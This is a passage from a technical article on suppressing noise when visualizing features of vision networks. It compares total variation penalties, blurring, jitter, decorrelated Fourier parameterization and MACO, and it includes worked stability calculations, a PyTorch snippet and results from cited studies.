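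Doubling the width and height of a smooth picture gives it four times as many pixels but halves each difference between neighbors. The sum of absolute differences (β = 1) therefore doubles (4 × ½), while the sum of squared differences (β = 2) stays the same (4 × ¼). For pixel-level noise, both sums quadruple, because a larger noise image has four times as many differences of the same size. Dividing by the number of pixels keeps the penalty on noise constant but reduces the penalty on the smooth picture to half its original value at β = 1 and a quarter at β = 2.

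A channel detects patterns of a fixed size in pixels, though, so a larger canvas usually adds more copies of them instead of enlarging the picture. With either exponent, the total penalty then grows roughly in proportion to the image's area.

The objective determines whether the activation grows with the canvas. Lucent's *Native Objectives* explains that the channel objective averages the activation over all positions, while the neuron objective reads it at one position. A channel average does not grow with the canvas, so a summed penalty becomes larger relative to it as the canvas grows. In static with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighboring values differ by ⅓ on average. The absolute differences in a 64 by 64 pixel color image of such static add up to 8,064, and a weight of 0.25 gives a penalty of 2,016. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same weight gives a penalty of 24,976, about twelve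 times as much. Dividing the penalty by the number of pixels removes this effect.

For a single unit, by contrast, it is better to sum the penalty, or to average it over a canvas of fixed size. Pixels outside the area that the unit responds to don't affect its activation, so a larger canvas doesn't change how strongly the objective affects the pixels inside that area. A summed penalty also keeps the same strength on those pixels, but an averaged penalty weakens on each pixel as the canvas grows.

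### Step size and flat regions

With the summed β = 2 penalty, plain gradient descent becomes unstable once the step size τ times λ exceeds 1/8, because each step multiplies a checkerboard's contrast by $1 - 16\tau\lambda$. At τλ = 1/16, the checkerboard disappears in one step. Between 1/16 and 1/8, its contrast changes sign at every step but still shrinks. At τλ = 0.15, each step multiplies the contrast by −1.4, so after ten steps a barely visible checkerboard is 29 times as strong. If the code divides the penalty by the number of pixels, the limit on τλ is multiplied by that number.

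This failure fills the image with fine, high-contrast noise that is easy to mistake for a sign of too little regularization, but raising the weight makes it worse. Halving the step size is a good test, since it reduces the noise if instability is the cause.

This limit does not apply to Adam, because Adam rescales the steps. But with a learning rate of 0.05 and pixel values between 0 and 1, a pixel can move by about 5% of the full range in one step, so it may keep oscillating around its best value. Lowering the learning rate near the end lets the image settle. Mahendran and Vedaldi did something similar for inversion, with 50 extra steps at a tenth of the original learning rate and no jitter.

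At β = 1, the isotropic form has a different problem, division by zero in flat regions. Wherever a pixel equals both its right and lower neighbors, automatic differentiation typically returns "not a number" for that pixel, and at the next step the network's convolutions spread the invalid value across the image. Starting from noise avoids this at first, but clipping can cause it later by setting neighboring pixels to the same limit. Padding the image with a constant color before computing the penalty causes it immediately.

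The usual small constant ε inside the root, $\sqrt{h^2+v^2+\varepsilon^2}$, makes the penalty differentiable everywhere. The penalty grows roughly in proportion to differences well above ε and roughly as the square of those well below it. On a scale of 0 to 1, ε = 0.001 is about a quarter of one gray level in an 8-bit image, too small to see. A smaller ε approximates true total variation more closely but requires smaller steps. In nearly flat areas the penalty behaves like the quadratic one with weight $\lambda/(2\varepsilon)$, so plain gradient descent with step size τ is stable only if τλ is below ε/4.

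The anisotropic form avoids the invalid values because software normally sets the derivative of $|h|$ at zero to 0. However, its gradient does not get smaller as a difference shrinks, so very small differences can keep overshooting zero.

This PyTorch function works for any β:

```python
def tv(x, beta=2.0, eps=0.001):
    p = x[..., :-1, :-1]
    h = x[..., :-1, 1:] - p
    v = x[..., 1:, :-1] - p
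    return (h**2 + v**2 + eps**2).pow(beta / 2).mean()
```

It averages over pixels and color channels, so it suits channel averages. Replacing `mean` with `sum` gives the version for single units.

### Too little and too much weight

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the May 2026 paper on diffusion models, compares penalty weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on six raw channels of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on six features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye.

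Without the penalty, some raw channels produced fragmented textures full of fine noise. A weight of 0.5 cleaned these up and kept the structure and colors, while weights of 1 and 5 smoothed away too much. The 0.5 weight was best for four of the six channels and tied with no penalty for a fifth. The sixth channel responded to fine, feather-like textures, and every weight above zero erased them.

The autoencoder features tolerated even less smoothing. Four of the six looked best with no penalty, one showed no clear difference and one improved at 0.5. At the higher weights, the images became almost uniform. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore chose 0.5 for raw channels and 0 for autoencoder features.

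These results probably understate what the penalty can do alone. The tested method already filtered high frequencies out of the gradient, applied small random transformations and started from an image generated by the diffusion model, so there may have been little noise left to remove. The penalty also acted on the model's compressed image, where each position represents an 8-by-8-pixel patch, so it could not directly smooth texture within a patch.

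With Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, 100 steps were enough, while runs of 1,000 or 2,000 steps added visible high-frequency artifacts. If an image saved early in the run looks cleaner than the final one, stopping sooner may work better than raising the penalty weight.

The target's activation helps distinguish a smooth feature from an over-smoothed image. If the optimized image activates the target less than ordinary photographs do, the penalty is probably too strong. A high activation does not prove that the penalty is set correctly. One raw channel in the diffusion study reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, but its images were still a jumble of fur and animal parts.

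### Total variation as a supporting term

Other recent methods rely less on the penalty. Instead of maximizing activations, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, typically 50 of them. Matching deeper layers brought out more of an object's shape but also more high-frequency noise, so the method still needed smoothing.

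Görgün and colleagues added total variation and a penalty on large pixel values to reduce the remaining noise. Both had a weight of 0.000003 for units inside the network, and 0.00001 for class outputs in the version that also weighs activations by their relevance to the class. The data terms and penalties are on different scales from Lucid's, so these weights don't show that the smoothing was weaker than with Lucid's weight of 0.25.

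The evidence for the penalty itself is only visual. To test the two weights, the paper shows sample images for units in ResNet50 but reports no scores. In a separate study, 58 people rated VITAL's images as clearer than those of competing methods, but that study did not test VITAL with and without total variation.

*SALVE* (December 2025) follows the classic method more closely. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the last pooled layer of ResNet-18 and maximized one feature at a time, starting from noise. The objective subtracts the isotropic β = 1 penalty and a penalty on squared pixel values. Before each pass through the network, the code pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 8, and randomly rescales and rotates it. In the published example, circular shapes emerge from the noise and then take on the dimpled texture of golf balls.

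Flovik did not compare runs with and without total variation, so the random transformations may have contributed as much to the clean result. The paper also gives no value for either penalty weight, so anyone repeating the experiment has to find them by trial. If the formula is implemented as written, with no constant under the root, a flat patch in the image can make the run fail.

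## Choosing between total variation, blurring, jitter and a decorrelated parameterization

Lucid's notebook, *VITAL* and *SALVE* all combine total variation with other defenses against noise, so it is hard to tell which one reduced the noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues ordered the defenses by how strongly they constrain the image. The order starts with optimization without a regularizer, followed by frequency penalties (total variation and blurring), transformation robustness (jitter, rotation and scaling), and learned priors, which rely on a second model that has learned what photographs look like. The strongest constraint is to skip optimization and search a dataset for the photographs that excite a unit most.

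Tighter constraints give more realistic images but weaker evidence about the network. If every photograph that excites a unit shows a dog on grass, we can't tell whether the unit detects dogs or grass. A learned prior has a similar drawback, because an image generator may draw a whole dog around a patch of fur even if the unit responds only to the fur. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* used a mild learned prior, a starting image from the diffusion model itself. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from random noise instead, the images for every channel and feature they tested became noise.

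### Frequency penalties and edges

Olah and colleagues object that frequency penalties discourage edges and other legitimate fine features along with the noise. This happened in the diffusion study, where the feather-like channel lost its texture at every penalty weight.

When the exponent β is 2, each neighbor pulls on a pixel in proportion to the difference between them, so a gradient step removes the same fraction of a pattern whether it is faint or strong. In the anisotropic form with β = 1, the pull is the same size for any difference, so a ripple of height 0.01 disappears by the time an edge of height 1 has lost about 1% of its contrast.

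A bilateral filter also preserves edges, because it averages each pixel with its neighbors but gives little weight to those of a very different color. Tyka (2016) used one in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* to visualize GoogLeNet classes such as "tarantula" and "pelican". The user must set the contrast that counts as an edge, and noise above that contrast survives. Olah and colleagues considered the filter only a slight improvement on blurring. Both edge-preserving methods rely heavily on contrast, so neither can separate faint fur from faint noise.

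### Blurring the image

At β = 2, total variation and blurring are nearly the same method. The derivative of the penalty at a pixel $x$ is twice the sum of its differences from its four neighbors $x_n$. With step size τ, a plain gradient step on the penalty is therefore

$$x \leftarrow (1-8\tau\lambda)\,x + 2\tau\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{4} x_n .$$

At τλ = 0.05, the new value is 60% of the old one plus 10% of each neighbor, which is a small blur. Each step adds 4τλ to the blur's variance, so 100 steps would produce a roughly Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 4.5 pixels if the network's gradient did not keep adding detail.

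Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, applied the blur directly. They alternated gradient steps on the activation with operations that made the image more regular, and blurred only every few steps to save computing time. They tried 300 random combinations of blurring, shrinking all pixel values and setting unimportant pixels to zero. Combinations worked better than single methods, but the best one was nearly pure blurring, with a Gaussian of width 1 every four steps. If the width is a standard deviation, that adds a variance of ¼ per step, the same as the β = 2 penalty at τλ = 1/16.

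Baust and colleagues describe blurring as a convenient and numerically stable way to apply the quadratic penalty (β = 2). A Gaussian blur multiplies each frequency in the image by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can't amplify a checkerboard, as a gradient step can when the step size times the penalty weight (τλ) exceeds 1/8. Someone who wants β = 2 with plain gradient steps might as well blur, because the penalty offers something blurring can't only when β is near 1.

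With Adam, the penalty is no longer exactly equivalent to a blur, because Adam rescales each pixel's step by the combined size of the network's and the penalty's gradients. The penalty therefore smooths less where the network's gradient is large. Adam's first step moves every pixel up or down by the same distance, so the penalty then affects only the pixels whose direction it reverses. A separate blur after each step smooths the whole image evenly, because Adam does not rescale it. Lucid's blur term is part of the objective, so with Adam it does not mix the image and its blurred copy in fixed proportions. The optimizer that Mahendran and Vedaldi used in 2016 also rescaled each pixel's step, so even in their images the β = 2 penalty only approximated a blur.

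### Blurring the gradient

Some methods blur the network's gradient before adding it to the image, rather than blurring the image itself. Baust and colleagues show that the results differ because blurring the image smooths each step's contribution again at every later step, while blurring the gradient smooths it only once.

Suppose that, before any blurring, the gradient adds one unit of strength to both a fine pattern and a broad one at every step, and that the blur keeps 50% of the fine pattern and 99.9% of the broad one. If the gradient is blurred at each step, the fine pattern has a strength of 50 after 100 steps and the broad one about 100. If the image is blurred instead, the fine pattern levels off at 1 and the broad one reaches about 95. Blurring the gradient therefore slows fine detail down but still lets it build up if the gradient keeps adding to it.

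When Baust and colleagues maximized the "king crab" output of VGG19, an image classifier, blurring only the gradient produced images with fine detail alone. Blurring the image itself produced both coarse and fine structure, including people in the background holding the crab, as they often do in the ImageNet training photographs. A user who blurred only the gradient could have missed this bias in the training data.

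### Jitter

In their 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote jitter as an average over random shifts of the image:

$$\min_x\; R_\alpha(x)+R_\beta(x)+C\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(\Phi(\mathrm{shift}_\delta\,x),\Phi_0)\big].$$

Here δ is a shift whose horizontal and vertical components are each drawn uniformly from 0 to $T-1$ pixels. Computing the average exactly would require a pass through the network for every shift, so the algorithm draws one new shift per step and approximates the average over many steps.

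Jitter counters the uneven gradients that downsampling produces by averaging them over many steps. When a three-pixel filter moves two pixels at a time, pixels alternate between feeding one output and feeding two. Shifting the image by one pixel swaps the two groups, so over many steps each pixel feeds 1.5 outputs on average.

Jitter can remove noise without softening edges, probably because the gradients from different shifts line up once the shifts are undone, while noise tied to the pixel grid doesn't line up and averages out. The gradients line up when a detector responds to a pattern wherever it appears, because its gradient then moves with the pattern. If the network were linear, the gradient wouldn't move, and jitter would simply blur it.

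Mahendran and Vedaldi compared images for AlexNet's "tree frog" output with and without jitter, and judged the structures in the jittered version "larger and crisper". Both versions used the total variation penalty, so jitter had an effect beyond the penalty's. However, they compared only one pair of images and reported no measurements. They set the jitter parameter $T$ to a quarter of the spacing between units, which allows shifts of up to 7 pixels for AlexNet's output layer, up to 3 for conv5 and none for conv1.

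The diffusion study tested jitter together with rotation and scaling. Without them, raw channels showed dense, repeating high-frequency artifacts. The mildest setting, a shift of one position with rotations of up to 5 degrees and slight scaling, was best in most cases, and stronger settings washed out the structure. The exception was an autoencoder feature that looked like a muddy crowd until stronger transformations turned it into cables, which also appeared in the photographs that activated it. Random transformations can therefore change what a viewer concludes about a feature, as well as how clean it looks.

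### Decorrelated parameterization

In photographs, neighboring pixels have similar values, and the strength of a wave falls roughly in proportion to its frequency. A decorrelated parameterization builds both facts into the coordinates. For a wave with frequency $f$, in cycles per image, the optimizer adjusts a number $z$ and the software computes the Fourier coefficient as

$$X = \frac{z}{f}.$$

A small positive number replaces $f$ for the flat-color term, where the frequency is zero. An inverse Fourier transform then turns the coefficients into pixels.

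By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is the gradient with respect to $X$ divided by $f$. Converting the step on $z$ back to $X$ divides by $f$ again, so the image changes by $1/f^2$ times as much as it would from a step on the pixels. Relative to a pattern with one cycle across the image, a pattern with 64 cycles grows 4,096 times more slowly than it would in pixel coordinates. Adam weakens this effect because it makes the steps on all the $z$ values about equally large. Only the conversion back to $X$ then slows the fine patterns, so the damping is closer to $1/f$.

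The new coordinates also simplify the β = 2 penalty. In its Fourier form, each wave's squared strength has a weight that grows roughly as $f^2$, which cancels the $1/f^2$ from the squared coefficient. For an image of $N$ by $N$ pixels,

$$R_2(x)\approx\frac{4\pi^2}{N^4}\sum |z|^2 .$$

The penalty becomes roughly an L2 penalty, a sum of squares that weights all frequencies equally. At the very highest frequencies, the true weight is about 40% of the L2 weight. A plain gradient step on $z$ shrinks fine and broad patterns at similar rates, so the penalty mainly limits contrast and no longer acts as a low-pass filter.

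Colors need separate treatment because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and used them to define new color coordinates that vary independently.

This change of coordinates is a form of preconditioning. Every image still corresponds to some set of $z$ values and gets the same score, so the best images are also the same. But the optimization follows a different path, and because activation maximization has many local optima, it can end at a different one.

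Olah and colleagues were unsure whether preconditioning merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as they ran it for exponentially more steps, so it might have reached the same images eventually. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer turned off. The diffusion study offers some evidence that preconditioning mainly delays the noise. Dividing the gradient by frequency improved or matched the result in all but one of twelve cases, yet the longest runs still developed fine artifacts. Delaying the noise may be enough in a run of limited length.

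The default recipe in *Feature Visualization* combines these coordinates with random transformations and includes no total variation term. It runs Adam for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, and before each evaluation it:

1. pads the image by 16 pixels;
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
3. scales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05;
4. rotates it by up to 5 degrees in either direction;
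5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels;
6. crops off the padding.

Olah and colleagues found that a decorrelated parameterization produced much better results than pixel coordinates, and produced them faster. They cautioned that the methods are difficult to compare fairly because each needs its own settings.

### The 2018 comparison with total variation

Baust and colleagues ran one of the few quantitative comparisons of total variation with an alternative. They filtered the gradients with a Sobolev filter, which multiplies each frequency component by $1/(1+\gamma s)$, where $s$ is that component's weight in the β = 2 penalty and γ sets the filter's strength. At high frequencies this factor falls off roughly as $1/f^2$, much like the scaling from plain gradient steps in decorrelated coordinates. A Gaussian filter falls off far faster and gave less crisp images of the king crab.

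The test used one photograph from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each photograph was reconstructed from a layer of one network, and a second network classified the result. The combined scheme filtered both the gradient and the image. The table shows how often the second network's top prediction was correct.

| Method | VGG19 reconstructions, classified by DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 reconstructions, classified by VGG19 |
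|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Sobolev-filtered gradient | 43.5% | 4.5% |
| Combined scheme | 13.8% | 10.4% |

With 1,000 images, the half-point gap between total variation and gradient filtering on VGG19 could easily be due to chance. The combined scheme lost most of the useful detail on VGG19 but did best on DenseNet121, a much deeper network on which no method did well. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a similar pattern for single layers of AlexNet, where deep layers needed a much stronger penalty than shallow ones.

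The test covers only inversion, and a second classifier may recognize an image that a person can't. For activation maximization, Baust and colleagues compared images by eye. Adding large random shifts and gradual enlargement to their schemes didn't significantly improve the results, perhaps because blurring had already removed most of the noise.

### Fixed magnitudes and later Fourier methods

The standard decorrelated method also failed on deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a set of patches. The resulting images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. This would be expected if the $1/f$ scaling only slows the growth of fine patterns, since a strong enough gradient would still produce them.

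Each Fourier coefficient of an image has a magnitude, which gives the strength of a wave, and a phase, which gives its position. The MACO method fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases. It has no penalty weight to tune, and it uses two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

The β = 2 penalty depends only on Fourier magnitudes, so it is constant and has no effect in a channel whose magnitudes are fixed. A penalty with β near 1 also depends on phase and could still favor a few clean edges over scattered texture, though Fel and colleagues did not test one.

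The MACO paper compared 500 class images per method on three networks. On ResNet50V2, six other classifiers recognized 82–97% of MACO's images, against 20–64% for the standard Fourier recipe. The transformations account for much of MACO's performance. In a separate test on one vision transformer, removing them raised MACO's FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, from 208 to 325. The Fourier recipe without transformations scored 313, so MACO's fixed magnitudes alone gave no advantage on that measure.

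Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more strongly. People who had seen MACO's images did better than those who had seen images from the Fourier recipe, and the Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualizations. This result is a reason not to judge any of these methods by how clean its images look. MACO also has a limitation, because its fixed magnitudes can hide a unit's response to images with an unnatural spectrum.

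Later work has mostly let the optimizer change the Fourier magnitudes. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which exaggerates features in an existing photograph, compared pixel, Fourier and MACO coordinates on InceptionV1 and chose Fourier. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) maximizes predicted brain responses with Fourier coordinates, random crops and small rotations over 2,500 steps of Adam.

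Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied Fourier optimization to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using 1,000 steps and random transformations. They credit the Fourier coordinates with suppressing noise, but their published algorithm doesn't divide by frequency. Without that division, a plain gradient step on Fourier coefficients changes the image exactly as a step on the pixels would, apart from the step size. If the code follows the algorithm, the transformations must have suppressed the noise. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) treats scaled and unscaled Fourier coordinates as separate options, so it helps to check which one a "Fourier" method uses before copying it. Zhu and Cangelosi still found large transformers hard to visualize. They used total variation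 only for a different task, smoothing the small changes that make a network misclassify a photograph.

### Costs and combinations

For most networks, a pass through the network takes far longer than any of these methods, so the main cost is usually tuning.

| Method | Cost | What it suppresses | When to combine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, β near 1 | A weight to tune for each kind of target; numerical trouble in flat regions | Faint texture and noise, with less damage to strong edges | With jitter, when optimizing raw pixels |
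| Total variation, β = 2 | A weight to tune; a limit on plain gradient steps | All fine detail, including edges | With jitter; adding a blur mostly repeats its effect |
| Blurring the image | A width and a frequency to tune | The same as β = 2 | With jitter, or with gradient blurring for very deep layers |
| Bilateral filter | A contrast threshold to tune; slower than a plain blur | Low-contrast detail | With jitter, when edges matter |
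| Blurring the gradient | A width to tune | Fine detail early in a run | With a light penalty, if noise returns in long runs |
| Jitter, rotation and scaling | Almost no computing time; lost structure if too strong | Patterns tied to exact pixel positions | With nearly every other method |
| Decorrelated parameterization | A Fourier transform per step; color statistics from photographs | Fine detail and unnatural colors early in a run | With random transformations; add a light penalty if noise remains |
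| MACO | An average spectrum from photographs; hides features with unnatural spectra | Excess energy at any frequency | With random crops and noise, for deep networks; β = 2 adds nothing |
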